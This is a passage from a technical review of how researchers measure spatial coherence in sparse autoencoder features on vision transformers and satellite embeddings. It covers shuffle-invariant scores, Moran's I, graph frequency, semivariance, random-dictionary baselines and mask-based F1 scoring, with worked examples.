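$$\text{MS} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.3}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1.15}{2} \approx 0.58.$$

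The fourth image has a weight of zero. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the first image has map A or map B.

Four active patches can be placed on this 4 by 4 grid in 1,820 ways, only nine of which form a 2 by 2 block. All 1,820 placements have the same FVU, pooled values and MS.

A score can use coordinates and still fail to distinguish the maps. The average position of the active patches is the centre of the grid in both A and B. The number of pairs of active patches that share an edge does distinguish them, since A has four such pairs and B has none.

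The example also shows why the codes have to move with the activation vectors. If the vectors stayed in the central block while the codes moved to map B, the SAE would miss the feature at four patches, with an error of 16 each, and wrongly reconstruct it at four others, with an error of 9 each. The FVU would rise to 100/48, or 2.08. So FVU does detect when a feature is active at the wrong patches for reconstruction. The pooled probe and MS would stay the same, because their formulas use the codes but not the patches' activation vectors.

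### The training loss has the same property

If training favoured whole regions, it might matter less that the scores don't. But Mencattini and colleagues proved in October 2026 that the usual training objective is also unchanged by a shuffle. Their Proposition 3.1 covers any SAE loss that adds up a reconstruction term and a sparsity term for each patch. With $D$ for the dictionary, now with one direction per row, it states that

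$$\mathcal{L}(PZ, D;\, PH) = \mathcal{L}(Z, D;\, H)$$

for every permutation $P$. The proof is the one for FVU with a penalty added. The reconstruction error is $\lVert PH - PZD \rVert^2 = \lVert P(H - ZD) \rVert^2$, and reordering the rows of $H - ZD$ doesn't change the sum of their squares. The sparsity penalty is a sum over the same codes in a new order.

The proposition means that the loss does not reward coherence in itself. Suppose four neighbouring patches show grass. One SAE uses a single feature on all four, and another uses one feature on two of them and a different feature on the other two. If both have the same error and the same sparsity penalty, their losses are equal, even though the first SAE's map covers the whole lawn and the second SAE's maps each cover half. Swapping map A for map B on a given photograph would still reconstruct it badly, as the FVU of 2.08 shows.

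The result has a probabilistic reading too. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable codes under certain assumptions, and the sparsity penalty expresses what those assumptions are before anyone looks at the data. A penalty $S$ that adds up over patches corresponds to a probability that multiplies:

$$p(Z) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i S(z_i)\Big) = \prod_i \exp\big(-\lambda\, S(z_i)\big).$$

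In a product of this kind, each patch's features are independent of every other patch's, so knowing that one patch shows grass doesn't make grass any more likely in the patch next to it. Mencattini and colleagues call this the independence prior. BatchTopK fits it less neatly because the patches in a batch share a limit on the number of active features, but that limit doesn't depend on which patches are neighbours.

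Common training practice reflects the same assumption. Mencattini and colleagues trained their standard SAEs on batches of 4,096 shuffled patches, while the version they trained with a spatial penalty needed batches of 16 complete images. For its steering tests, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* trained SAEs on two randomly chosen token vectors per image, which rarely came from neighbouring patches.

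### Scores that do change

Some scores for SAE features do depend on location. The most direct approach is to compare a feature's map with an object's outline, patch by patch. If the outline covers the central block of the 4 by 4 grid, map A has an F1 score of 1 and map B has an F1 score of 0.

This comparison measures overlap but not arrangement, which becomes clear if the outline moves too. Suppose the labels "grass" and "not grass" travel with their patches, so that map B now has a scattered outline to match. Its F1 score is 1 again, because F1 only counts how many patches are in the map, the outline or both. A second version of the shuffle test, in which the labels move as well, therefore separates scores that depend on arrangement from those that depend only on overlap:

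| Score | Only vectors and codes move | Labels or captions move too |
|---|---|---|
| FVU, pooled probing, image-level MS | No change | No change |
| F1 against an outline, patch by patch | Changes | No change |
| AIS, from captions of grid cells | Changes | Little change |
| Ratings of highlighted maps | Changes | Changes, if the picture moves too |
| Active pairs that share an edge | Changes | Changes |

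AIS, the caption-based score, belongs with the overlap measures because it depends on whether the feature is active in the cells that fit its description. If whole cells moved together with their captions, the score would stay about the same, apart from any effect of the order in which the language model reads them. Chiaburu and colleagues ran a control in which they shuffled the captions, and AIS fell to about zero. This control resembles the first version of the test, because shuffling captions while the activations stay fixed has the same effect as shuffling activations while the captions stay fixed. If the captions also moved between images, part of the fall occurred because captions were paired with the wrong scene rather than the wrong place within a scene.

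Ratings can also depend on location if the rater can see where the feature is active. Mencattini and colleagues showed a language model seven photographs for each feature, each beside a copy with the active patches tinted red and outlined. The model scored from 1 to 10 how consistently the active region showed the same thing, which they call monosemanticity, and how completely and tightly the highlighting covered that thing. A shuffle would move the red tint to other parts of the picture, so both ratings could change. It would not change which photographs were chosen, because they ranked images by the feature's total activation over all patches. Ratings of a feature's top images shown without highlighting therefore cannot change.

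A score can also change in the test for reasons that have little to do with spatial structure. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes use only the last token, so shuffling would usually change their input by putting a different token last, but the order of the other tokens would make no difference.

### How space enters through the backbone

The proofs concern the score formulas, with the activation vectors taken as given. These vectors contain a lot of spatial information, which the standard scores can reflect indirectly.

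The effect of scrambling a satellite image's pixels before running a model depends on the backbone. Benson and colleagues studied two models that would respond differently. AlphaEarth uses attention over space, so its vector for one pixel also depends on the surrounding pixels, and scrambling would change the vectors themselves. Tessera computes each vector from a single pixel's measurements over a year, so scrambling would change only the order of the vectors.

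Absolute position can affect a score in the same way. Mencattini and colleagues averaged DINOv2's activation vectors over many images, separately for each grid position. The main directions of variation among these averages still resembled the grid. An SAE that failed to reconstruct this component would have a higher FVU. The score would then reflect position, but only through the contents of each vector, so shuffling the vectors would not change it.

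A score that cannot depend on how a feature's activations are arranged may still correlate with their arrangement. Only experiments can show whether SAEs with more coherent maps tend to have a better or worse FVU. Even if they do, the correlation could differ between backbones or training methods, so FVU would be a poor substitute for measuring coherence directly.

Where a feature activates would matter little if the vectors in an image were unrelated to one another, because a coherent map would then be a coincidence. Mencattini and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of a patch's activation its neighbours explain. Since any two patches of the same image have something in common, they repeated the measurement with equally large sets of random patches from that image. The true neighbours explained more, so being close together matters beyond being in the same image. Nearby patches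 were also more similar than distant ones at every layer.

The comparison with random patches controls well for shared content, but it doesn't show why neighbours are informative. Neighbours often show the same object, and they also have similar positions, which the backbone encodes. Subtracting the average vector for each grid position before comparing patches would help separate these two explanations. The independence prior is wrong for these activations in either case, but a good feature doesn't have to have a solid activation map. A feature for windows should be active in separate places on a building's front, and one for a thin pole may cover only a narrow line of patches.

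### Order in text

SAEs on language models have the same gap, but for token order instead of position in a grid. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) first derived the independence prior for tokens, and Mencattini and colleagues adapted the argument to patches. In the language models that *Priors in Time* studied, the 500 preceding tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation vector. Some of that would be expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would capture about a quarter of the variance of a random vector. The paper also found that activations became more complex further into a text, whereas the standard objective assumes that the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position.

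Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar dependence in individual features. After a feature had been active, they measured how strongly later activation vectors still pointed along its direction. This alignment faded more slowly in real documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents. Because the control left each sentence intact, the difference must come from what connects sentences across a document. In a second experiment, they used the features' earlier activations to correct the SAE's reconstruction of later tokens. This lowered the error when the earlier activations came from the same document, but not when they came from the control.

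## Measuring spatial structure without labels

An activation map is a grid of numbers. Long before SAEs, statisticians had ways to measure whether the high values in such a grid lie close together. These measures can be computed from the map alone, without object outlines or a name for the feature, so a researcher can apply them to every feature of an SAE, on any backbone.

### Average activity by grid position

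The simplest measure is L0 computed separately for each position on the grid. The researcher encodes $n$ images and counts the features active at position $i$ in each:

$$L_0(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[z^{(t)}_{ij} > 0\big].$$

If this average is the same everywhere, the SAE uses as many features at the edge of the frame as in the middle. A peak means it uses more features in that part of the frame.

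Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found such a peak in their SAEs for CLIP, which used more features on patches near the centre of the image than near the border, from the first layer to the last. The counts were high everywhere, at 300 to 700 active features per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2.

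They suggest that central patches contain more information, which is plausible because photographers tend to centre their subjects. But the backbone also encodes each patch's position, which could produce a central peak whatever the photograph shows. A control from *Sparse Groundings*, a benchmark for auditing claims about visual representations, would help test this by keeping the coordinates of selected patches but removing the image content. If the peak remained on blank images, content couldn't be the whole explanation. Another test would be to crop the photographs so that their subjects sit off-centre, since a peak caused by content should move with the subjects.

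The same calculation can be applied to a single feature by recording the share of images in which it is active at each position. This would reveal a feature that always activates along the top row. It measures absolute position but not how the active patches are arranged within an image. For example, one feature might cover each dog with a solid block of patches, while another activates on the same number of patches scattered at random. If dogs are equally likely to appear anywhere, both features will be active equally often at every position.

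### Moran's I

Moran's I does measure arrangement. It is a kind of correlation between each patch's value and those of its neighbours. For a map with values $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and mean $\bar{z}$,

$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(z_i - \bar{z})(z_j - \bar{z})}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if patches $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Two neighbours that are both above the mean, or both below it, add a positive product to the numerator. A high value next to a low one adds a negative product. A positive $I$ therefore means that similar values lie together, and a clearly negative $I$ means that high values tend to have low neighbours.

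Maps A and B from the previous section, each with four active patches on a 4 by 4 grid, show how this works. Both have a mean of 0.75, so an active patch is 2.25 above the mean and an inactive one is 0.75 below it. The squared deviations add up to 27. If only patches that share an edge count as neighbours, the grid has 24 links:

| Link between | Product | Links in map A | Links in map B |
|---|---|---|---|
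| Two active patches | 5.06 | 4 | 0 |
| An active and an inactive patch | −1.69 | 8 | 12 |
| Two inactive patches | 0.56 | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of products | | 13.5 | −13.5 |

The formula counts each link in both directions, so the weights add up to 48 and the numerator is twice the sum of products. This gives $I = (16/48) \times (27/27) = +1/3$ for map A and $-1/3$ for map B, although all the standard scores were identical for these two maps.

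If we scatter the values at random, the average score is $-1/(N-1)$, or about −0.07 on this grid, rather than exactly zero. It is slightly negative because the patches' deviations from the mean add up to zero, so if one patch is above the mean, the others are slightly below it on average. On a 16 by 16 grid, the average score is only −0.004.

The usual way to measure how far a score is above chance is to shuffle the values and recompute $I$ many times. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) applies this method to a different kind of map, a grid on which a model has placed medical variables. It randomly permutes the variables' importance values over fixed positions to test whether the variables that matter most to a prediction cluster together.

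There are 1,820 ways to place four active patches on the 4 by 4 grid, and 37 of them score at least 1/3, so a shuffle scores at least as high as map A about 2% of the time. For one feature chosen in advance, this is reasonable evidence of clustering. But if we judged each of an SAE's 3,072 features on one such map, about 60 would score this high by chance. Larger grids and more images make such false positives much rarer.

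Moran's I also depends on things that have little to do with a feature's quality. Map A's block scores 0.33 in the centre of the grid, 0.44 against an edge and 0.56 in a corner, because patches at the border have fewer inactive neighbours. A feature active on a single interior patch scores −0.11, below the chance average, although one patch may be the right size for a dog's nose. A feature that activates on the left half of every photograph, regardless of the photograph's content, scores 0.67, twice map A's score.

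### Graph frequency

Mencattini and colleagues use a measure based on the differences between neighbours. They treat the patches as a graph, a set of points joined by links, and add up the squared difference across each link:

$$f = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{\text{links}} (z_i - z_j)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}.$$

The numerator is the map's Dirichlet energy, which is large when the map changes sharply from one patch to the next. The denominator is the map's total variation around its mean, so doubling all the feature's values leaves $f$ unchanged. The constant $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest value the ratio can have on that graph, which keeps $f$ between 0 and 1. A feature's score over a dataset comes from summing the numerators and the denominators separately over all images before dividing, so images in which the feature's map varies most count most.

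The frequency is low when the map changes gradually or has a few large regions, and high when it alternates from patch to patch, as a chequerboard does. When links join patches that share an edge, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 6.83 on the 4 by 4 grid. Map A has eight links across which the value changes by 3, so its frequency is $(8 \times 9)/(27 \times 6.83)$, or about 0.39. Map B has twelve such links, so its frequency is about 0.59.

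The average over all shuffles is

$$f_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{2E}{(N-1)\,\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $E$ is the number of links. It is 0.47 on this grid for every feature, because the formula contains nothing about the feature's values. But it does depend on the choice of links. Mencattini and colleagues link each patch on a 16 by 16 grid to as many as 12 others, up to two steps away, and the same formula then gives about two thirds. A feature with a frequency of 0.5 would be rougher than chance on the small grid and smoother than chance on theirs. Dividing by the shuffled average makes such scores easier to compare. It gives 0.83 for map A and 1.25 for map B, with 1 as the chance level, a version statisticians call Geary's C.

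Mencattini and colleagues calculated the frequency of every feature in a standard TopK SAE for DINOv2, and most were towards the high end. This would happen if the SAE had broken large regions into pieces or if it had many features for edges and small objects, and frequency alone can't distinguish the two.

### Semivariance and correlation length

Moran's I and graph frequency each reduce a map to one number for one choice of neighbours. Semivariance uses pairs of locations at many separations, so it can show the scale on which a feature varies. Benson and colleagues use it for SAE features on satellite maps. For a separation $h$, with $P_h$ the set of location pairs that far apart,

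$$\gamma(h) = \frac{1}{2\,|P_h|}\sum_{(s,s') \in P_h} \big(z(s) - z(s')\big)^2.$$

They divide this by the feature's variance $\sigma^2$. The result is close to 0 when locations at separation $h$ have nearly the same value, and close to 1 when their values are unrelated. It typically starts low and rises towards 1 as $h$ increases.

The nugget and the correlation length are useful summaries of the curve. The nugget is the normalised semivariance at the smallest separation, so a high nugget means the feature often changes between adjacent pixels. The correlation length is the smallest separation at which the curve reaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. A feature for hedges would have a shorter correlation length than a feature for a climate zone.

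The next table compares all three measures on maps A and B:

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Average over all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's I | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Graph frequency | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Normalised semivariance at one patch | 0.89 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

The last two rows contain the same information when computed over the same links, since both come from the sum of squared differences between adjacent patches. Semivariance adds information only when the map is large enough to have several separations. On these small maps, the curve is already above 0.63 at a separation of one patch, so A and B have the same correlation length. At two patches along a row or column, both maps have a value of 1.33.

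### Differences between backbones

These measures describe the map, and the map depends on the backbone as well as the SAE. In *ViSAEBench* (2026), Gohil, Sheng and Feng estimated how much each contributes. They trained 60 SAEs on the same ImageNet images, using five vision transformers of the same size that had been trained in four different ways. They scored each SAE on seven metrics, including a new one for spatial coherence.

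On the spatial metric, the SAEs trained on four of the five backbones all had strong spatial structure. The fifth backbone was a Masked Autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, and none of the SAEs trained on its activations had more spatial structure than chance. Someone who had studied only one backbone might have credited the SAE with the backbone's structure or, if that backbone was the Masked Autoencoder, concluded that SAEs produce scattered features.

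The same pattern held for most of the other metrics. The choice of backbone explained more than 90% of the variance in scores on three of the seven metrics and more than 60% on five. SAE settings mattered more than the backbone only for reconstruction error. Gohil and colleagues conclude that evaluations on a single backbone often measure the backbone more than the SAE.

The share of variance explained by the backbone depends on which backbones and SAEs are in the sample. Suppose the SAEs on one backbone have an average coherence of 0, those on each of the other four average 0.5, and the scores within each backbone have a standard deviation of 0.05. The backbone then explains 94% of the variance, even though four of the five backbones have the same average. The share would fall if the SAEs had more varied settings. The result is a strong reason not to compare SAEs across backbones, but it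 doesn't show that SAE design has little effect on any given backbone.

The study also found two disagreements between metrics. The first was between reconstruction error and how well the SAE's output preserves the backbone's performance on a task, which had a rank correlation of −0.70 across backbones. A negative correlation is a disagreement only if both metrics are scored in the same direction, so the SAEs with better reconstructions tended to preserve performance less well. Five backbones are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the finding fits what Delisle and Tan showed about FVU, which can look excellent on one backbone because a single direction has most of the variance.

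The second disagreement was that monosemanticity did not predict accuracy on fine-grained classification, where the classes are closely related. Gohil and colleagues explain that a feature can be consistent without separating the classes. For example, a feature that fires on all birds and nothing else may have one clear meaning, but it does not help distinguish a sparrow from a finch.

Chiaburu and colleagues also found that most standard metrics for vision SAEs are no more than moderately correlated with one another. Two of the three exceptions involved a score they call coherence, which describes the directions in the dictionary, not how a feature's activations are arranged in an image.

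### SAE features on satellite maps

In November 2026, Benson and colleagues ran the most detailed test of label-free spatial measures. Their study is especially useful because they also applied the measures to a frozen-decoder baseline.

They used precomputed embeddings from AlphaEarth and Tessera, which are vectors of 64 and 128 numbers per pixel. From each they took 210,000 square tiles, 640 metres wide and scattered over the world's land, and kept about 100,000 for testing. Their main SAEs were ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs with 1,024 features, about 16 of them active per pixel. The frozen-decoder baseline was a BatchTopK SAE of the same size and sparsity, with a random dictionary and a trained encoder.

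They also compared the SAEs with the raw embedding dimensions and three standard ways of re-expressing them. These were principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The results for AlphaEarth were as follows, with medians over features in the two middle columns:

| Representation | Correlation length | Moran's I | Variance unexplained at L0 = 16 |
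|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 1,240 km | 0.65 | 68% |
| PCA, ICA and NMF | 200–270 km | 0.27–0.37 | 30–32% |
| Trained SAEs | 20–33 km | 0.15–0.24 | 2.7–6.6% |
| Frozen-decoder baseline | 23 km | 0.21 | 22% |

A typical raw dimension changes mainly between distant regions, while a typical SAE feature changes over tens of kilometres. SAE features also vary more within a single tile. Separations below 640 metres accounted for a median of 23 to 32% of a feature's variance in the SAEs, compared with 9% for the raw dimensions.

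The correlation lengths are rough because the tiles provide pairs of pixels up to 630 metres apart and pairs at least 13 km apart, but none in between. The correlation length fell in this gap for 13 to 21% of the SAE features. The gap is far too small to explain the difference between 1,240 km and 20 to 33 km.

Sparsity alone could produce much of the difference in correlation length, so the shorter lengths don't by themselves show that the SAE has found finer concepts, such as fields and roads in place of climate zones. Suppose a raw dimension varies as a smooth wave around a circular route 10,000 km long. Its correlation length is about 1,900 km. A sparse feature that is active only on the 200 km around the wave's peak, or 2% of the route, has a correlation length of about 124 km, although it carries no information that the raw dimension lacks.

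Benson and colleagues found that this happens with the largest features. In the Matryoshka SAE, six features accounted for 40% of the total squared activation. For five of the six leading principal components, one of these features had the closest direction in the whole dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to 0.79, compared with typically about 0.41 for the closest of 1,024 random directions. Each such feature covers one end of a component and is therefore active in only part of the world. About 91% of AlphaEarth's variance lies between tiles, so training an SAE to reconstruct favors using its largest features for regional differences. These features mainly encode where a pixel is, and a concept found on several continents may then be split among several of them.

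The Moran's I in the table also measures large-scale structure. Benson and colleagues averaged each feature over a whole tile and compared the average with those of the eight nearest tiles in a sample of 1,500. With so few tiles spread over the world's land, neighbours are typically hundreds of kilometres apart. Because each tile is averaged, rearranging the pixels within it wouldn't change the score, just as it doesn't change the result of a pooled probe.

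### What the random dictionary reproduces

The frozen-decoder baseline had a median Moran's I of 0.21, and the trained BatchTopK SAE had 0.22. Two more baselines with different random starting points scored 0.21 and 0.23. On Tessera, the baseline scored 0.21 and the trained SAE 0.22. The correlation lengths were also similar. None of these measures can show that an SAE has learned a good dictionary, because a dictionary that has learned nothing scores about the same.

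The likely reason is that neighbouring places have similar embeddings. The embeddings closest to a random direction in activation space therefore tend to belong to places that lie together on the map. An encoder that activates a feature only for those embeddings will produce a patchy but coherent map. The spatial structure comes from the embeddings, and sparsity determines how much of the map each feature covers.

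The learned dictionary's advantage is in reconstruction. On AlphaEarth, the trained BatchTopK SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, while the random-dictionary baseline left 22%, about eight times as much. On Tessera the figures were about 8% and 47%. A random dictionary is a fairly weak baseline for reconstruction, though. When Benson and colleagues kept each pixel's 16 largest PCA coefficients instead, 12% of AlphaEarth's variance remained unexplained, which is four to five times as much as the trained SAE left.

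The study's third test used labels. Benson and colleagues collected 14 published maps of land cover, soil, roads and similar properties, and sorted the maps' classes into 20 groups, such as water or cropland. A feature counts as aligned with a group if its AUC is at least 0.65 for any class in the group. It also counts if it separates a class by not activating on it. The number of groups a feature is aligned with is a rough measure of how many meanings it has.

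The median raw AlphaEarth dimension was aligned with 12 of the 20 groups. Of the 672 Matryoshka features that separated any class better than chance, 88% were aligned with at most one group (8% with exactly one and 80% with none). A feature aligned with no group may represent something the maps don't include, or nothing a person would name. The baseline did just as well on this measure. Of its 974 features that separated any class, 89% were aligned with at most one group, and 234 were aligned with at least one, compared with 136 for the Matryoshka SAE.

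The formula for the AUC explains why. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of a class's pixels and never on any others. A random pixel of the class outscores a random other pixel whenever the feature is active on it, and otherwise the two tie, which counts as half:

$$\text{AUC} = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+p).$$

To reach 0.65, a feature must be active on at least 30% of the class's pixels. With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 1.6% of all pixels, so most features can't reach 0.65 for any common class. A sparse code of this size will therefore almost always have a low count.

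Some measures did favour the trained SAEs. A trained BatchTopK SAE had at least one feature with an AUC of 0.60 or more for 140 of 159 classes, compared with 129 for the baseline, although this was a single run of each and the raw dimensions covered 151. Benson and colleagues also computed GeoMS, which Betti and colleagues had proposed for models that encode geographic coordinates. It has the same formula as the MonoSemanticity score, but replaces the similarity of two images with the closeness of two places:

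$$s_{nm} = \exp\!\big(-d_{nm} / 500\,\text{km}\big),$$

where $d_{nm}$ is the distance between them. A feature active equally everywhere would score 0.008 on their sample of AlphaEarth tiles. The baseline averaged 0.102 and the trained SAEs averaged 0.125 to 0.144. All the trained SAEs scored above all three baselines, so the difference seems real, but the baseline had already made 69 to 81% of the gain over the uniform level. It isn't clear that a higher GeoMS is better, either. A perfect feature for rivers would be active on every continent and have a low score, while a feature that merely marks central Australia would have a high one.

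### Differences the measures miss

Benson and colleagues looked at individual maps and saw differences between trained and random dictionaries that did not show up in the summary scores. Three Matryoshka features were active mainly on woody vegetation, one in the wet tropics, one in dry savannas and one in cold northern forests. The tropical feature was especially concentrated, with 80% of its 2,000 most active tiles in a tropical rainforest climate.

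The frozen-decoder baseline also had features like these. For each of the three climates, 98 or 99% of its best feature's top tiles were in that climate, compared with 93 to 96% for the best Matryoshka feature, so the random dictionary is slightly better by that measure. But its features covered only part of each climate zone. The one for dry savannas was active in the Sahel but not in southern Africa, South America or Australia. Within their top tiles, the baseline's features were active on almost every pixel, while the trained features' activity varied from place to place. The trained features therefore followed the vegetation more completely both across the globe and within tiles, at least in the three chosen examples. A measure of coverage might detect this difference more systematically.

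They also tested whether SAE features divide forests into meaningful types, using a stricter comparison than a random shuffle. They assigned each forest tile to one of up to six features and checked how well the resulting groups matched independent maps of biomes and natural vegetation. They repeated this with 50 random divisions of the same forests into compact areas of the same sizes. The SAE's groups did not match the maps significantly better than the random divisions did ($p = 0.31$ for biomes and 0.14 for natural vegetation). Climate and vegetation change gradually, so any division of the world's forests into compact areas will match such maps to some extent.

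Another experiment used the codes to estimate where a model's predictions are unreliable. Benson and colleagues trained a simple model to predict tree canopy height, applied it to places increasingly unlike its training data, and tested whether a new pixel's distance from the training pixels predicted the size of the model's error. On AlphaEarth, distances between SAE codes ranked the errors better than distances between raw embeddings in 77 of 88 tests, with a median gain of 0.17 in rank correlation. An untrained random code gained 0.19. On Tessera, the SAE gained 0.21 and the random code only 0.07, so training seems to have helped there. For predicting elevation, the SAE brought almost no gain on either set of embeddings.

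### Choosing the controls

A spatial score needs a shuffled control because its value at chance is often not what a reader would expect. Chance is −0.07 for Moran's I on a 4 by 4 grid, 0.47 for graph frequency on the same grid, and about 0.67 for graph frequency with more links. Shuffling the patches within each image also flattens the average activity by position, and the random variation that remains shows how large a peak could arise by chance.

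The shuffle is a low bar, however. It destroys every trace of spatial order, so nearly any code for a spatially smooth set of activations will beat it. A random dictionary of the same size and sparsity keeps the backbone's structure and removes only what the SAE learned about directions. The two controls together narrow down the explanations for a score:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
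| No better than the shuffle | The features are scattered or very small, or the backbone's activations have little structure for the SAE to use |
| Better than the shuffle, but similar to the random dictionary | The backbone's structure and the sparsity of the code are enough to explain the score |
| Better than both | Training the dictionary made the maps more coherent, though not necessarily more accurate |

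In the first case, the next step is to check the backbone's own activations. Moran's I for the raw dimensions, or the similarity of neighbouring activation vectors, would show whether the SAE lost spatial structure or the backbone's activations had none. The Masked Autoencoder result makes this check worthwhile even for a well-known backbone.

In the second case, the score is no evidence for the dictionary, though the trained features could still be useful, because a backbone's spatial structure is real and a good feature should reflect it. The comparison also depends on the data. A random dictionary may not match trained SAEs as closely on photographs, because satellite embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the activation vectors of most vision transformers, and their maps extend over continents.

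With both controls, these measures are most useful for finding features and SAEs that deserve a closer look. Average activity by position can identify features tied to one part of the frame. Graph frequency can pick out features with fragmented maps, including some that are fragmented for good reason, such as a feature for windows. Semivariance can reveal differences between SAE designs that coarser measures don't. On AlphaEarth, the median nugget of the Matryoshka SAE was 0.035, compared with 0.013 for ReLU and 0.016 for BatchTopK, so its features changed more often between adjacent pixels. These measures can't determine whether that extra detail follows real boundaries on the ground or is noise, because they don't take into account what lies at those pixels. Map A, for example, scores 1/3 on Moran's I whether its central block covers the grass or misses it.

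## Measuring agreement with labelled regions

Segmentation datasets record where the grass is in an image, so we can use them to check whether a feature's active patches cover it. In ADE20K, annotators assigned the pixels of indoor and outdoor scenes to classes such as wall, grass and lamp. The usual benchmark version has 150 classes. We can test overlap directly by comparing a feature's map with a class's mask, which is the set of pixels assigned to that class.

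### From a mask to a score

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Convert each mask to the patch grid, for example by giving each patch the label that most of its pixels have.
2. Choose a firing threshold, and count the feature as active wherever its value exceeds it. Mencattini and colleagues use a threshold of zero.
3. For each pair of feature and class, count the patches in both the map and the mask (true positives, TP), in the map only (false positives, FP) and in the mask only (false negatives, FN).
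4. Compute precision, recall, F1 and intersection over union (IoU) from these counts.
5. For each class, keep the feature with the highest F1, then average these best scores over the classes.

The formulas for the fourth step are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \quad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Suppose a dog covers 20 patches of a 16 by 16 grid. A feature fires on 15 patches, and 12 of them are on the dog, so there are 12 true positives, 3 false positives and 8 false negatives. Precision is 12/15, or 0.80, and recall is 12/20, or 0.60. F1 is 24/35, or about 0.69, and IoU is 12/23, or about 0.52.

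F1 and IoU rank features for a class in the same order, because IoU = F1/(2 − F1). But IoU is lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, so an IoU of 0.52 in one paper and an F1 of 0.69 in another can represent the same level of agreement.

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If we label it "animal", its precision is a perfect 1, and if we label it "dog", its recall is 1. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. (They treat the label as a prediction of the activation, so they use the names precision and recall the other way round.)

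They turned this idea into two tests for any score. A good score should fall if half of the correct labels are deleted at random, and if many wrong ones are added. In the dog example, deleting half of the mask would leave about 6 true positives among 10 labelled patches. Recall would still be 0.60, but F1 would drop from 0.69 to 0.48. Adding 20 patches where the feature does not activate to the original mask would leave precision at 0.80 but lower F1 to 0.44.

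Only five of the 18 scores Oikarinen and colleagues examined passed both tests: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC, which Benson and colleagues used for land-cover classes, failed. If half of the dog's labels were missing, the AUC of the feature's on-off map would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78, because a few false positives have little effect on AUC when the feature is correctly off in more than 200 patches.

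### Allowing for the backbone

A low F1 can be due to the backbone rather than the SAE. If the backbone's vectors don't distinguish the class clearly, no SAE trained on them could have a good feature for it. For each class, Mencattini and colleagues therefore train a linear probe on the original activation vectors and divide the best feature's F1 by the probe's. If the feature scores 0.45 and the probe 0.75, the normalised F1 is 60%.

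The comparison includes only classes for which the probe's F1 is above 0.6. Without this limit, a feature with an F1 of 0.08 would score 80% on a class where the probe's F1 was only 0.10. Because of the limit, two backbones may be scored on different classes, so their averages aren't directly comparable.

An ordinary TopK SAE on DINOv2, with 16 features active per patch, had a normalised F1 of 57.5%, so its best single features reached a little over half the F1 of classifiers that could use all 768 numbers.

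For each class, Mencattini and colleagues count patches only in images that contain that class. A sheep feature that also fires on clouds therefore loses precision only when the clouds are in an image with sheep. Including every image would make the test stricter and lower the scores.

### Thresholds and precision-recall curves

A threshold of zero counts faint activations as much as strong ones, as in Klotz and colleagues' label matching. Suppose the dog feature also has a value of 0.1 at 30 patches outside the dog, while its 15 original patches have values above 1. At a threshold of zero, its precision falls to 12/45 and its F1 to 0.37. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 is still 0.69.

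When Mencattini and colleagues raised the number of active features per patch in a TopK SAE from 8 to 256, the variance explained rose from 61% to 91%, but normalised F1 fell from 58% to 48%. For ReLU SAEs, normalised F1 fell from about 52% to 28%. The threshold of zero may help explain these drops, because allowing more active features admits more weak activations, which count as false positives at that threshold. The features themselves may also have become worse, and the two effects can't be separated without repeating the test at other thresholds.

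A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so there is no need to choose one. The area under the curve, often called average precision, summarises it in one number. For a feature that ranks patches at random, this number is about the share of patches that show the class, which might be 0.15 for sky and 0.001 for a bottle.

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) used this area to test an SAE trained on CLIP's patches. They matched features with classes on ADE20K's training images and scored them on 2,000 validation images. The SAE averaged 0.399 over the 150 classes, compared with 0.302 for attention maps from LLaVA-NeXT and 0.098 for those from BLIP-2, two models that process images and text. The SAE's average varied little across four SAEs trained from different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The baselines are fairly weak, however, because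 attention maps show how a model combines information and aren't trained to outline objects.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on DINOv3 and compared a ReLU SAE with older methods of finding structure in data:

| Method | Precision on a feature's top 16 patches | Mean average precision | Classes with a feature at 0.3 or above |
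|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 0.80 | 0.03 | 3% |
| PCA | 0.61 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.70 | 0.09 | 8% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.75 | 0.22 | 26% |

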